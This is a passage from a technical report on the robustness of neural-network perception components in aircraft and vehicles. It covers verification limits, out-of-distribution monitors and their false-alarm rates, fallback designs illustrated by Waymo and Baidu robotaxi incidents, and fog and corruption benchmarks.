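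The probability of stability depends on the noise the tester chose. A high probability does not imply worst-case stability, because an attacker can sometimes find a harmful disturbance that random sampling would practically never produce. The probability of failure in service also depends on how often such noise occurs, so the probability of stability alone does not determine it.

Suppose 95% of signs appear in clear weather, 3% at 1,000 metres, 1.5% at 500 metres and 0.5% at 200 metres. Weighting the two detectors' shares by these frequencies gives the last row of the table.

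| Measure | Detector A | Detector B | Better |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lowest visibility tested with a loss of at most five points | 1,000 m | 500 m | B |
| Lowest visibility tested with at least 90% of signs found | 500 m | 1,000 m | A |
| Robustness score at 200 m | 0.41 | 0.76 | B |
| Share of all signs found in service | 97.5% | 91.8% | A |

An engineer who reports only one of these rows has already favoured one of the detectors.

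### What formal verification can prove

Testing covers only the disturbed inputs that someone generated, while formal verification aims to prove a property for every input in a region. One family of verification methods, abstract interpretation, encloses the permitted inputs in a simple shape, such as a box, and passes the shape through the network. If the final shape contains only acceptable outputs, the property holds. The interval bound propagation that the helicopter team used belongs to this family.

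The shapes usually include values that the network can never produce. Consider a tiny network with one input:

*f*(*x*) = 3 · max(0, *x*) − 2 · max(0, *x*)

For positive inputs, *f*(*x*) is simply *x*, so inputs from 1 to 1.2 give outputs from 1 to 1.2. A method that uses intervals calculates that the first term lies between 3 and 3.6 and the second between 2 and 2.4. It treats the two terms as independent and concludes that the output lies between 0.6 and 1.6. If the requirement is an output below 1.5, the network satisfies it, but the method cannot prove that it does. More elaborate shapes account for both terms depending on the same *x*, but they require more computation. Solvers, which translate the whole network into a system of constraints, can give exact answers for some types of network but work poorly on large ones.

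*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes the field's annual competition. A typical task includes a network, one image, a maximum disturbance size and a time limit. The tool must either prove that no permitted disturbance changes the network's answer or produce one that does. A correct result earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 150, while running out of time carries no penalty, so the rules strongly discourage guessing.

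The networks in the 2026 competition range from artificial test cases with about 100 parameters to an image classifier with 138 million. Those for aircraft collision avoidance have five inputs and about 13,000 parameters. One set of tasks uses vision transformers, a modern type of image model. The proposers cut these to two or three layers to make verification feasible, and the smaller models classify only about 60% of undisturbed images correctly. The tasks allow a disturbance of 1/255 of the brightness range, which is one step on the usual scale. The proposers made the test deliberately hard by removing tasks that a basic method could already prove, but fog changes an image far more than one brightness step does.

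Each of these proofs covers only a small region around one image, so even a thousand of them leave the next image uncovered. *MLEAP Final report*, the project's executive summary by Galibert, Belkacem and colleagues, concludes that current methods can mostly verify only such local properties, except where a component has few inputs. If a component receives speeds and angles, for example, an engineer can specify the valid range of each input and ask for a proof over all those ranges, but nobody can specify the set of all valid images of a taxiway.

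Proofs that cover many inputs also tend to concern limited properties, such as the absence of overflow in the weight estimator. According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), formal methods can give strong guarantees for selected properties, but researchers have not used them to check whether a network matches its intended policy on every possible input.

Even a proof can depend on a numerical tolerance, because the mathematics usually assumes exact numbers and computers round them. Earlier editions of the competition accepted counterexamples slightly outside the stated limits, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could be counted as correct under the rules. The organisers now require the disturbed input to stay exactly within its limits, but they concede that the result for a case very close to a boundary may still depend on the details of the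 arithmetic.

A proof also applies only to one trained network, not to its design, so a developer who retrains a verified network after adding foggy images to the training data has to repeat the proofs. Networks that differ only in the random numbers used to start training can differ greatly in how much robustness a verifier can prove, a problem named in the title of *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026). MLEAP treats the stability of the training process as a separate property, which developers check by retraining the model on a slightly different data set and testing whether its performance stays within a set margin.

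Galibert and colleagues recommend combining methods. They rate statistical tests as suitable for stability but limited by the number of possible inputs, and formal methods as suitable but practical only locally. They say empirical methods such as field trials offer less confidence. Combining methods seems right for a perception component, because proofs can cover sensor noise around selected images, but fog and glare need measured curves.

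### Bounded disturbances and bounded effects

The measures so far compare inputs with outputs at a single moment. Control engineers also ask how long the effect of a disturbance lasts. A system has input-to-state stability if its deviation *x*<sub>*t*</sub> from the desired state always obeys

|*x*<sub>*t*</sub>| ≤ *β*(|*x*<sub>0</sub>|, *t*) + *γ*(largest disturbance so far)

The *β* term depends on the initial deviation and fades with time, and the *γ* term grows with the disturbance. If a deviation halves at every step and then receives a new disturbance of at most 1, the bound is 0.5<sup>*t*</sup> · |*x*<sub>0</sub>| + 2. A deviation that starts at 8 is therefore at most 3 after three steps, and the bound approaches 2 even if the disturbances never stop. Doubling the maximum disturbance raises this long-run bound to 4.

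Rungger and Tabuada extend this idea to systems that combine physical motion with software, where a disturbance may be a lost message as well as a noisy sensor. Engineers assign a cost *I* to each disturbance and a cost *O* to each departure from the desired behaviour. A system is robust if, at every time *t*,

*O*<sub>*t*</sub> ≤ max<sub>*t*′ ≤ *t*</sub> *μ*(*γ*(*I*<sub>*t*′</sub>), *t* − *t*′) + *ρ*

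Here *γ* converts the size of a disturbance into the size of its effect, *μ* shrinks the effect over time, and *ρ* is a constant allowance. If *γ* doubles the size, *μ* halves the effect at each step and *ρ* is zero, a single disturbance of size 3 can have an effect of up to 6 at first, then 3, then 1.5. Rungger and Tabuada point out that some earlier definitions require only that the effect be proportional to the disturbance. A robot that stays one metre off course permanently after a brief sensor fault could satisfy those definitions but would fail this one.

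Computer scientists reached a similar idea from specifications in the form of Burton's contract. As *Robustness-by-Construction Synthesis* (2022) points out, these specifications let a system do anything once an assumption about the environment fails. In *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis*, Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues (2014) imagine a flight control system that has to work as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. When the 101st plane arrives, a system that meets only the letter of its specification may stop serving every plane. It would be better to ignore the extra plane or respond a little more slowly.

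Their principle is that a small violation of the assumptions should cause only a small violation of the guarantees. One way to measure this is to count the time steps in which each is violated and limit the worst-case ratio of guarantee violations to assumption violations. In another of their examples, a system must grant requests from two users but never both at once, on the assumption that the users never ask simultaneously. If they do so once, a good design refuses one request and continues as before, so one violated assumption causes one violated guarantee. A design that ignores all later requests has no finite ratio, because the violations of its guarantees can continue indefinitely.

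*Synthesizing Robust Systems with RATSY* (Bloem, Gamauf and colleagues, 2012) presents a tool that builds systems automatically from specifications. It uses a weaker condition, under which a finite number of violated assumptions may cause only a finite number of violated guarantees. This rules out permanent failure, but one bad input could still cause a million bad outputs. A worst-case ratio has a different weakness, which is that it lets a system perform as badly in milder conditions as in the worst case. *Specification and Reactive Synthesis of Robust Controllers* (2019) addresses this by combining guarantees that must hold under relaxed assumptions with a requirement to do as well as possible whatever happens.

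These methods work on systems whose rules engineers can write down. For a learned component, nobody can derive the function *γ* that relates fog to missed signs, so engineers have to estimate it from tests, and an estimate is not a guarantee. They can still use the theory to decide what to look for. Detector A loses seven points between clear weather and 500 metres of visibility, then 51 more by 200 metres, so a single test at 500 metres would miss the larger drop. Engineers should also check how soon the component recovers once the fog clears, because post-processing that combines several images can carry an error forward.

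### Better in fog, worse in glare

Ranking components by robustness requires a single scale. In the example, detector B finds 70% of signs in dense fog and detector A finds 40%. Suppose that in strong glare A finds 85% and B finds 50%. A then has the higher plain average, at 62.5% compared with 60% for B. If dense fog is twice as common as strong glare and the average is weighted to match, B scores higher, at about 63% compared with 55% for A. Neither detector is more robust in general, and any single score depends on a choice of weights that can't be determined from the tests.

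A natural solution is to keep a separate scale for each condition, as Schnitzer and colleagues do when they set a threshold for each disturbance to their track detector. Robustness is then a profile, and one component is more robust overall than another only if it does at least as well on every scale and better on at least one. When neither of two detectors meets this test, the operators of a foggy airport and a sunny one could reasonably choose different detectors. Bloem and colleagues describe a similar method for choosing which violated assumptions a system should tolerate. If tolerating one makes it impossible to tolerate another, the method gives the specifier every combination that no other combination strictly improves on.

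Separate scales answer the objection, but the profile gets longer with each condition and omits combinations such as fog with a low sun unless someone measures them too. The scales also have different units, so an engineer cannot tell whether a visibility of 200 metres is as severe as a sun five degrees above the horizon. Engineers can make the scales comparable by expressing severity as rarity, so that they compare fog that occurs one day a year with glare that occurs one day a year. This works only where someone has recorded how often each condition occurs, and a rare condition is not necessarily dangerous.

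### Stable but wrong

MLEAP warns that local stability does not imply local performance. A detector that always answers "no sign" is perfectly stable, but less extreme detectors can also give stable wrong answers. Suppose that a detector classifies 940 of 1,000 test images correctly, and a verifier proves its answers stable on 750 of the 1,000, including 40 that it classifies wrongly. The figure worth reporting is the 71% of images on which the answer is both correct and proven stable, rather than the 75% on which it is proven stable.

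The 40 stable errors may be more harmful than unstable ones, because the sign detector in Pai's example combines the answers from a short run of images. It can outvote an error that appears in only one image, but a stable error is likely to persist through the whole run. A stability figure on its own is therefore weak evidence of safety, though advocates of the degree view can fairly reply that stability was never meant to replace accuracy.

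### Distances in pixels

A more serious difficulty is that the distance measure may be the wrong one. In the earlier table, painting over a sign changes the image a tenth as much as dimming it does, measured by *L*<sub>2</sub>. A developer who wants the detector to tolerate the dimming might set *δ* slightly above 10,000. The strict stability condition would then require the same answer with and without the sign, so a detector that met it would have to be wrong on one of the two images. *L*<sub>∞</sub> avoids the problem here, but it can fail in the same way when fog has almost hidden a sign, because the sign may then differ from its background by only a few levels.

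Kuriabov, Miller and Li (2026) object in *Optimized Instance Alteration for Explaining and Assessing Robustness of Classifiers* that disturbances limited only by such distances are typically imperceptible and lack meaning. Their method searches for a change that moves an input to a chosen class, and penalises scattered edits in favour of coherent ones, such as changes along the edge of an object. A table then records how often changes within a tolerance can turn each class into each other class. For the sign detector, the table would separate "sign" becoming "no sign" from the less dangerous reverse error. The tolerance still depends on how the method scores a coherent change, so the scoring still involves a choice of distance.

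Galibert and colleagues suggest distinguishing disturbances by level, from single pixels through objects and scenes to whole scenarios. Engineers can measure some of the higher-level disturbances directly, for instance by grading fog by visibility in metres instead of by brightness levels. However, they cannot then prove robustness, because a proof needs a mathematical description of every permitted image.

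Two sets of tasks in the verification competition try to keep both. In one, which Ladner and colleagues describe, a network steers an aircraft along a taxiway from camera images. A second network, placed in front of it, generates those images from four numbers: the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading error and two that represent changes in the environment. A tool can then verify the combined network over ranges of position and heading. This gives the distance a physical meaning, but the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, which are unlikely to include flickering lamps if its training data contained none.

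## Detecting unfamiliar inputs and falling back to a safe action

Proofs and measured curves describe how a learned component behaves under disturbances chosen in advance, but an aircraft will eventually meet others. Many engineers therefore rely partly on the surrounding system. They hold that a component need not perform well on every input, as long as the system detects when the component has become unreliable and then does something safe. For example, they would accept a sign detector that is useless at night if a runtime monitor detects darkness and turns on a light warning the crew to expect no alerts. The EU AI Act allows for this approach by letting providers achieve robustness through backup plans. A backup helps only if the alarm comes in time and the fallback is safe.

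### Inputs to process and inputs to intercept

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), an assessment catalogue from the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS, sorts inputs by whether the developers intend the component to process them correctly. Robustness concerns inputs that are noisy, damaged or at the edge of the intended range, but that the component should still process correctly. Inputs that nobody should expect it to process correctly fall under a separate heading, "intercepting errors", and a detection mechanism has to catch them before the output does harm.

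One example in the catalogue is a voice assistant that receives speech in a language it was not built for. The assistant could misinterpret the speech as an instruction to order a product, and a conventional signal check would usually not detect the problem. Even a fixed machine beside a conveyor belt can receive an unfamiliar input if a person ends up on the belt.

If a sign detector's operational design domain (ODD) includes rain but not darkness, the detector should be robust to rainy images, and the system should intercept night images. The catalogue uses "out-of-distribution" only for data outside the intended range, a narrower sense than EASA's.

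Scholz, Schäfer and colleagues (2025) make a similar distinction, treating robustness as a property of the component and resilience as a property of the system around it. Their white paper, *Ensuring Trustworthiness of AI-Enhanced Embedded Systems Illustrated by AI-Based Motor Control*, comes from the chip maker Infineon and the research institute Fraunhofer IKS.

| Domain | What copes with the input | Example for the sign detector |
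| --- | --- | --- |
| Nominal | The component | A clear image in daylight |
| Robustness | The component, within its tolerance | The same image with some sensor noise |
| Resilience | The monitor and the fallback | A night image that the monitor flags |
| Failure | Nothing | Flickering sign lamps that no check recognises |

The boundary between the middle two rows is partly a choice. Poretschkin and colleagues note that a component often moves gradually from robust behaviour to failure, for instance as noise increases. In such cases, they require developers to justify where detection should begin.

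A developer can also use that choice to make a weak component look good. Suppose a detector makes 60 errors on 1,000 images, and a monitor rejects the 200 hardest images, which contain 50 of the errors. The error rate drops from 6% on all the images to 1.25% on the remaining 800, but the crew has no working alerts for a fifth of the images. An error rate for a monitored component therefore means little without the share of inputs that the monitor rejects.

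### How a monitor turns an image into an alarm

A 512 by 512 pixel colour image consists of 786,432 numbers. Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues (2024) point out in *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* that many statistical methods for detecting unusual data work poorly with so many. EASA wrote the report with Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops avionics based on neural networks.

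A monitor usually begins by reducing each image to a few numbers. These can be measures that engineers choose, such as average brightness, contrast and texture. Engineers can also train an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and then tries to reconstruct it. The autoencoder learns to reconstruct images like those in its training data, so a poor reconstruction suggests an unfamiliar image.

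Next, the monitor calculates a score. One common score is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input lies from the average of the training data and takes into account how the features vary together. For two features it is

*d* = √( (*z*<sub>1</sub>² − 2*ρz*<sub>1</sub>*z*<sub>2</sub> + *z*<sub>2</sub>²) / (1 − *ρ*²) )

where *z*<sub>1</sub> and *z*<sub>2</sub> are the distances of each feature from its average, in standard deviations, and *ρ* is the correlation between them.

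Suppose the training images have an average brightness of 120 with a standard deviation of 20, and an average contrast of 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Brighter images usually have more contrast, with a correlation of 0.6. An image taken in thick fog has a brightness of 150 and a contrast of 20, so *z*<sub>1</sub> = 1.5 and *z*<sub>2</sub> = −3, and its distance is 5.1. If brightness and contrast were uncorrelated, the distance would be 3.4. The correlation raises the distance because an image that is both bright and low in contrast goes against the usual pattern.

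The monitor then compares the score with a threshold. Developers typically set the threshold by scoring ordinary images kept out of training and deciding how many false alarms to accept. If the two features follow a normal distribution, a threshold of 2.45 flags 5% of ordinary images and a threshold of 3.03 flags 1%. The image in thick fog scores above both. An image in thinner fog, with a brightness of 135 and a contrast of 34, scores 2.67, so the monitor flags it only at the lower threshold.

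Pre-processing can prevent a monitor from detecting unusual inputs. Many systems brighten dark images to a standard level before passing them to the network. Cima and colleagues warn that a brightened image may still contain less information than one that was bright to begin with. A monitor that measures brightness after this step will not detect that the original image was dark, so it should also score the original.

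Finally, the alarm has to come early enough. Poretschkin and colleagues require developers to set a maximum detection time that depends on the fallback. An aircraft that has to brake before a restricted area needs an earlier alarm than one that only has to switch off a display.

### Limits that apply to every detector

Cima and colleagues describe these methods as statistical tests, which provide evidence but never a definite yes or no. Every such test has two error rates, one for ordinary inputs that it flags and one for unfamiliar inputs that it misses. A better design can reduce both, but only up to a point. For any detector,

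detection rate − false alarm rate ≤ *TV*(*P*, *Q*)

The total variation distance *TV* between the distribution of ordinary inputs, *P*, and the distribution of unfamiliar ones, *Q*, is 0 if the two are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. A monitor's detection rate can exceed its false alarm rate by at most this distance. For example, if the distance between images taken in ordinary daylight and images taken in light fog is 0.6, no monitor with a 5% false alarm rate can catch more than 65% of the foggy images.

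Reducing an image to a few numbers can only shrink this distance. An image taken in light fog and one taken at dusk may have the same brightness and contrast, and a monitor that uses only those features then cannot tell them apart. Cima and colleagues explain that if the reduced data do not fit the expected distribution, the original data do not fit it either, but the original data may also fail to fit when the reduced data do.

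The distribution *Q* is also unknown for conditions nobody foresaw. A monitor that accepts 95% of ordinary images will accept every image that resembles them in the features it measures, even if the image is unusual in other ways. A claim that a monitor "catches 95% of unfamiliar inputs" therefore applies only to the kinds of input in its test set.

As a partial remedy, the Fraunhofer catalogue proposes that developers split their data into structurally different parts, treat one part as outside the intended range, retrain the component on the rest and check whether the monitor flags the part they removed. For instance, the team behind the sign detector could leave out every image with rain. This is a much better test than adding artificial noise, because it checks the monitor on a real condition that is missing from the retrained component's training data. However, it still covers only conditions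 that somebody thought to record.

### One correct alarm in 527

Even a monitor with good error rates can produce alarms that are nearly always wrong. Suppose that 1 frame in 10,000 is truly out of specification, and that a monitor flags 95% of those frames and 5% of the others. In 10,000 frames it will raise about 0.95 correct alarms and 500 false ones. The probability that an alarm is correct is

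(0.0001 × 0.95) / (0.0001 × 0.95 + 0.9999 × 0.05) ≈ 0.0019

or about 1 in 527. The cause is the rarity of the condition, so raising the detection rate to 100% would barely change the result. Only a lower false alarm rate helps. The table assumes that the detection rate stays at 95% and that the camera takes ten frames a second.

| Share of ordinary frames flagged | Alarms that are correct | False alarms per hour |
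| --- | --- | --- |
| 5% | 1 in 527 | 1,800 |
| 1% | 1 in 106 | 360 |
| 0.1% | 1 in 12 | 36 |
| 0.01% | 1 in 2 | 4 |

A crew that received 1,800 false alarms an hour would switch the monitor off. Requiring several alarms in a row is an obvious improvement. If false alarms were independent, five in a row would occur with probability 0.05<sup>5</sup>, or about once in 90 hours of operation.

False alarms on successive frames are unlikely to be independent. Cima and colleagues argue that when a model works in a region with little training data, an error on one frame makes an error on the next more likely. The same reasoning applies to a monitor, because an unusual but harmless building stays in view for many frames. Requiring several alarms in a row removes isolated glitches but does little about false alarms caused by the scene.

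Out-of-specification frames also come in groups. A rate of 1 in 10,000 frames could mean one five-minute fog bank in 833 hours of operation. For such a rare condition, the useful figures are how many fog banks the monitor detects, how quickly it detects each one, and how many false alarms it raises per hour. Developers who report only per-frame rates leave the operator to work these out.

The number of false alarms an operator can accept depends on the fallback. A car can slow down slightly many times a day without much harm, but it can't stop in its lane that often. Under the Fraunhofer catalogue, developers assign a response to each kind of input they intend to intercept, so they can use a sensitive threshold for a mild response and a stricter one for a disruptive response.

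### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong outputs

A monitor that compares inputs with the training data detects unfamiliar inputs, but an operator cares about wrong outputs, and the two overlap only partly. Suppose a sign detector processes 10,000 images and gets 30 of the 300 unfamiliar ones and 194 of the 9,700 familiar ones wrong. A monitor that flagged every unfamiliar image and no others would raise 300 alarms, 270 of them unnecessary, and would catch only 30 of the 224 errors. Unfamiliar images are five times as likely to cause an error, but there are too few of them to account for most errors.

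Scholz and colleagues designed their tests around this difference. In their system, a neural network replaces a physical sensor by estimating the position of an electric motor's rotor from two currents and two voltages. They disturbed these signals as a faulty sensor or timing problem might, and checked whether at least 95% of the estimates stayed within 3 degrees of the true position. They wanted a detector to raise no alarms for disturbances the network tolerated, and more alarms as the estimates became worse.

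The comparison covered four detectors. Two measure an input's distance from the training data, one using the Mahalanobis distance and the other a variant called diagonal distance, which needs less computation. The other two estimate how dense the training data are around an input, one using smooth curves and the other histograms.

| Disturbance | Best detector | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scaling error, random noise or changed motor load | Diagonal distance | Fell short of the desired behaviour |
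| Signals shifted in time | Mahalanobis distance | Fell short |
| Constant offset | Histograms | Fell short |
| Short dropouts, stuck values and spikes | None detected them | Accepted, because the network passed its own test |

No detector handled every disturbance, and Scholz and colleagues conclude that this kind of detection may not be enough by itself. They suggest simple system-level checks for scaling errors, offsets and time shifts. The result is discouraging because the conditions favoured the detectors. The team tuned the threshold separately for each detector and disturbance, but nobody knows in advance which fault a motor in service will have. The detectors also had only four input signals to model, which is far easier than modelling the pixels of a camera image.

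The last row is also open to some doubt, because those faults affected only about 1% of the test data. A network could be wrong on nearly every affected sample and still pass. The team would have to measure the error on those samples alone to establish that the missed alarms were harmless.

Checking the output avoids some of these problems. In an example from the Fraunhofer catalogue, a system estimates that a pedestrian is moving at 35 km/h, and the implausible value triggers a check by a second unit. Such an output check works whether or not the image was unfamiliar, but it does not detect a pedestrian the system missed, since there is no speed to check.

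Engineers can also use the confidence a classifier reports with each answer. If the classifier is well calibrated, about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Cima and colleagues report that modern neural networks are often poorly calibrated. Developers can correct the confidence values after training using held-out data, but the correction is valid only for inputs similar to those data. Reported confidence is therefore least reliable on the unfamiliar inputs that a monitor should catch.

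Some systems run several models and treat disagreement between them as a warning. This can catch wrong outputs on both familiar and unfamiliar images, unless the models make the same mistake. The catalogue requires developers who combine such measures to show that the risk of the measures failing together is manageable.

### Passing control to a simpler function

Cima and colleagues describe an architecture from ASTM F3269-17, a standard for unmanned aircraft. A complex function, which may be a neural network, normally controls the vehicle. When a safety monitor detects a dangerous condition, a switch gives control to a simpler recovery function. Engineers develop the monitor, the switch and the recovery function to conventional standards, so that the system stays within safe limits even if nobody can assure the complex function. In one of the standard's examples, the complex function is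 a human pilot, and the other parts prevent the aircraft from flying into the ground.

An experimental taxiing system shows how this works with a learned component. A neural network finds the centreline in camera images so that the aircraft can follow it. The monitor can stop the aircraft for any of three reasons:

- satellite and inertial navigation place it too far from the centreline
- a conventional vision algorithm disagrees strongly with the network about where the centreline is
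- an autoencoder finds the image unlike the training data

The designers did not rely on the autoencoder for safety. The navigation check deserves more trust because it does not need an image. It detects whether the aircraft is in danger of leaving the taxiway, whatever the reason. The autoencoder can still be useful because it may warn of an unfamiliar image before the aircraft has drifted.

Cima and colleagues doubt that this architecture is a general solution. A monitor that has to recognise another aircraft on the runway, like a guard that has to judge fog from an image, would be at least as hard to assure as the system it monitors. In that case, they argue, engineers would do better to work on the main system. Even a perfect monitor guarantees only that the system detects failures, not that it does its job, and a detector that is switched off half the time gives no protection during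 that time. They therefore want the network and its OOD monitor together to meet a high assurance level, and they reject lowering that level because there is an outside safety monitor.

Daedalean sells neural networks for aircraft, so it has a commercial interest in arguing that engineers should assure the network directly. The argument is still sound for tasks where only a camera can detect the danger. Where a simple instrument can measure the danger, as in the taxiing example, a conventional monitor can limit the harm from almost any error in the network.

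If a score hovers around the threshold, control could pass back and forth between the network and the fallback several times a minute, and each change might disturb the vehicle. Engineers can reduce this switching by requiring the score to be clearly on the safe side of the threshold before control returns to the network.

### When stopping is the hazard

Many road vehicles and robots stop as their fallback. This option is attractive because a simple system can apply the brakes, but Cima and colleagues point out that standing still may not be safest on a highway or a runway. An aircraft in flight cannot stop. Two recent failures of robotaxi fleets provide evidence from city streets.

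On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut the power in much of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo designed its driverless taxis to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask a remote worker to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. A spike in confirmation requests created a backlog, and some of the resulting delays added to the congestion.

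Fortune (2025) described cars that stopped in the middle of an intersection, forcing other drivers to swerve around them. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) quoted a report that Waymos had blocked some emergency vehicles. Waymo suspended its service that evening.

Asking for help is a reasonable fallback for one car at one broken traffic signal, but it failed in the blackout because a single cause triggered it in many cars at once. Suppose remote staff can answer 60 requests a minute and 80 arrive each minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last of them will wait another ten minutes. A safety analysis that multiplies the small probability of one car stopping by the small probability of a slow answer would not account for this backlog. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society observed that some robotaxis were also blocking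 others, and that such a jam may be hard to clear if the operator treats each car as independent.

The second failure happened in Wuhan, China, on the evening of 31 March 2026. At least 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped, many in the middle of the road, and police blamed a "system failure" (Reuters, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say*, 2026). According to Gioino (2026), some passengers were trapped for up to two hours on overpasses and elevated roads. Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis suffer mass malfunction on Wuhan roads* (2026) mentions minor collisions, and Wang's *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (2026) describes videos of stopped cars that other vehicles had hit from behind. Police reported no injuries.

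The Wuhan incident is evidence about the fallback rather than about OOD monitors, because an unfamiliar image probably played no part in it. Caixin Global describes the stops as safety stops that the suspected failure triggered. On an elevated road with fast traffic and no way out on foot, a stationary car endangers its passengers and the drivers behind it.

A better design has several fallbacks and chooses among them based on where the car is. The car might slow down, leave at the next exit or pull onto the shoulder, and stop in its lane only if nothing else works. These alternatives require more perception than stopping in the lane. To reach the shoulder, the car has to find it and check that it is clear, possibly with the same cameras that triggered the alarm. The safest fallback may therefore depend on a component that the system has just flagged as unreliable, unless a separate sensor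 can guide the car instead.

### Waymo and freeway construction closures

Waymo's cars have also failed in the opposite way, by driving on when they should have slowed down or stayed out. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, lists 13 cases of cars entering freeway construction zones. Six occurred in Phoenix in April, when cars drove past signs marking a ramp as closed. Waymo restricted freeway driving and added what it called operational mitigations. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones that marked a closed lane.

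The report gives two causes. In some cases the system did not recognise the construction zone, and in others it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. A monitor might help with the first problem by flagging an unfamiliar scene, but not necessarily with the second, in which the car may have perceived the cones correctly and then chosen the wrong action. Construction zones are also a foreseeable part of freeway driving, so a car that is supposed to drive there needs to handle them correctly. If it only flagged them as unfamiliar, it would be left without a usable plan.

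Waymo recalled the software on 3,871 vehicles. The new version was meant to recognise construction zones better and give them more weight against other hazards. It also slows the car when it detects that the car may be in such a zone. This is a sensible fallback, because slowing down does little harm if there is no construction zone. Waymo began to return to freeways on 25 June.

Three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 on 5 November, according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) describes a separate incident in which a Waymo appeared to try to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred the company's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing "recurring incursions" into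 places where people were working. Waymo responded that there were no injuries or collisions, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026).

These events are weak evidence of how often the system fails. The recall report counts entries into closed zones but not the closures that cars avoided, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from it. The events are stronger evidence that a fix for known cases may not cover the next one, since cars entered closures again after the April changes and again after the recall. The DMV's statements describe what the cars did in November but not why, so they don't show whether the perception, the choice of action or the new slowdown was at fault.

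Waymo also paused freeway driving everywhere else. Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*, lists five areas where Waymo's cars had used freeways, three of them outside California. Both the ban and the pause remove freeways from the cars' operating domain. The cars can avoid freeways using only a map, without having to recognise construction zones, and the service continues on surface streets. To return to California's freeways, Waymo has to provide evidence that its cars can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles.

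## How perception performance falls under faults and unusual conditions

A runtime monitor has time to react if a component's performance falls gradually, for example as a car drives into thickening fog, but it may get no warning before a failure if performance collapses from one frame to the next. Measuring robustness as a degree also depends on how performance falls, because a few measured points describe a curve only if performance doesn't change unexpectedly between them. In perception tests, average performance usually falls gradually as weather worsens, whereas a single flipped bit in memory can have no effect or ruin the output.

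### Weather, blur and noise

Most tests of image quality follow the design of ImageNet-C (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which applies 15 computer-generated corruptions, including noise, blur, snow and fog, to photographs from ImageNet, a standard set of labelled images. Each corruption has five levels of severity. The labels remain valid because the corruptions don't change what the object is. Each corrupted image also has a clean original, so researchers can attribute a new error to the corruption. *DRIVE-C* (Aher, 2026) applies this scheme to driving, with 12 corruptions at five levels on ten short video clips.

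Designers choose the severity levels and often space them unevenly. *RESBev* (2026) darkens images by multiplying their brightness by 0.85, 0.325 and 0.3, so nearly all the change from the mildest to the most severe level comes between the first two levels. A graph of performance against level number would show a sharp drop there even if the model responded smoothly to darkness.

A physical unit avoids this problem. Panwar, Varshney and Patil (2026), in *FogDrive*, simulated 666 driving scenes in clear air and at visibilities of about 165, 100 and 50 metres. They calculated each foggy pixel *I* from the clear pixel *J*:

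*I* = *J* · *t* + *A* · (1 − *t*), where *t* = e<sup>−*βd*</sup>

*A* is the light that the fog scatters toward the camera, *β* is the fog's density and *d* is the distance to the object, so distant objects fade first. The team trained YOLOv8-m, a widely used object detector, to find vehicles and tested it on 7,188 frames at each level. The scores are mean average precision (mAP), which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed and false detections.

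| Visibility | Trained on clear images | Trained on clear images, with software that removes fog | Trained on fog of the same density |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clear | 0.692 | – | – |
| 165 m | 0.561 | 0.627 | 0.693 |
| 100 m | 0.459 | 0.557 | 0.716 |
| 50 m | 0.272 | 0.438 | 0.647 |

The detector trained on clear images gets steadily worse as fog thickens. Its mAP falls by 1.6 points (hundredths) for every 10 metres of visibility lost between 165 and 100 metres, and by 3.7 points per 10 metres below 100 metres. Plotted against fog density, which is inversely proportional to visibility, the decline is close to a straight line. Most of the loss comes from missed vehicles. The share of vehicles found fell from 62% to 25%, while the share of detections that were correct fell only from 81% to 69%. A check for implausible outputs would therefore catch little of the problem.

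Performance fell less evenly for LiDAR, a sensor that measures distances with laser pulses. A LiDAR detector trained in light fog scored 0.913 at 165 metres, 0.888 at 100 and 0.755 at 50. Even relative to the increase in fog density, the second drop is about twice as steep as the first. The densest fog leaves almost no laser returns from beyond about 36 metres, so engineers could have predicted the steeper drop from the physics of the sensor.

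*MSC-Bench* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested six detectors that combine cameras and LiDAR, using recordings from the public nuScenes driving data set. Under most disturbances, performance fell roughly linearly over three levels of severity. In fog, it held up at visibilities of 300 and 150 metres, then dropped sharply at 50. If fog density is again inversely proportional to visibility, going from 150 to 50 metres adds four times as much fog as going from 300 to 150, which may explain much of the drop.

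They also froze camera and LiDAR frames with a probability of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. Performance again fell sharply only at the last level, which uneven steps cannot explain because these levels are evenly spaced. *Benchmarking the Robustness of LiDAR-Camera Fusion for 3D Object Detection* (2022) found a linear decline over nine levels, with 10% to 90% of frames stuck. The two tests used different models and ways of freezing frames, so a developer can't assume either pattern of decline for a new detector.

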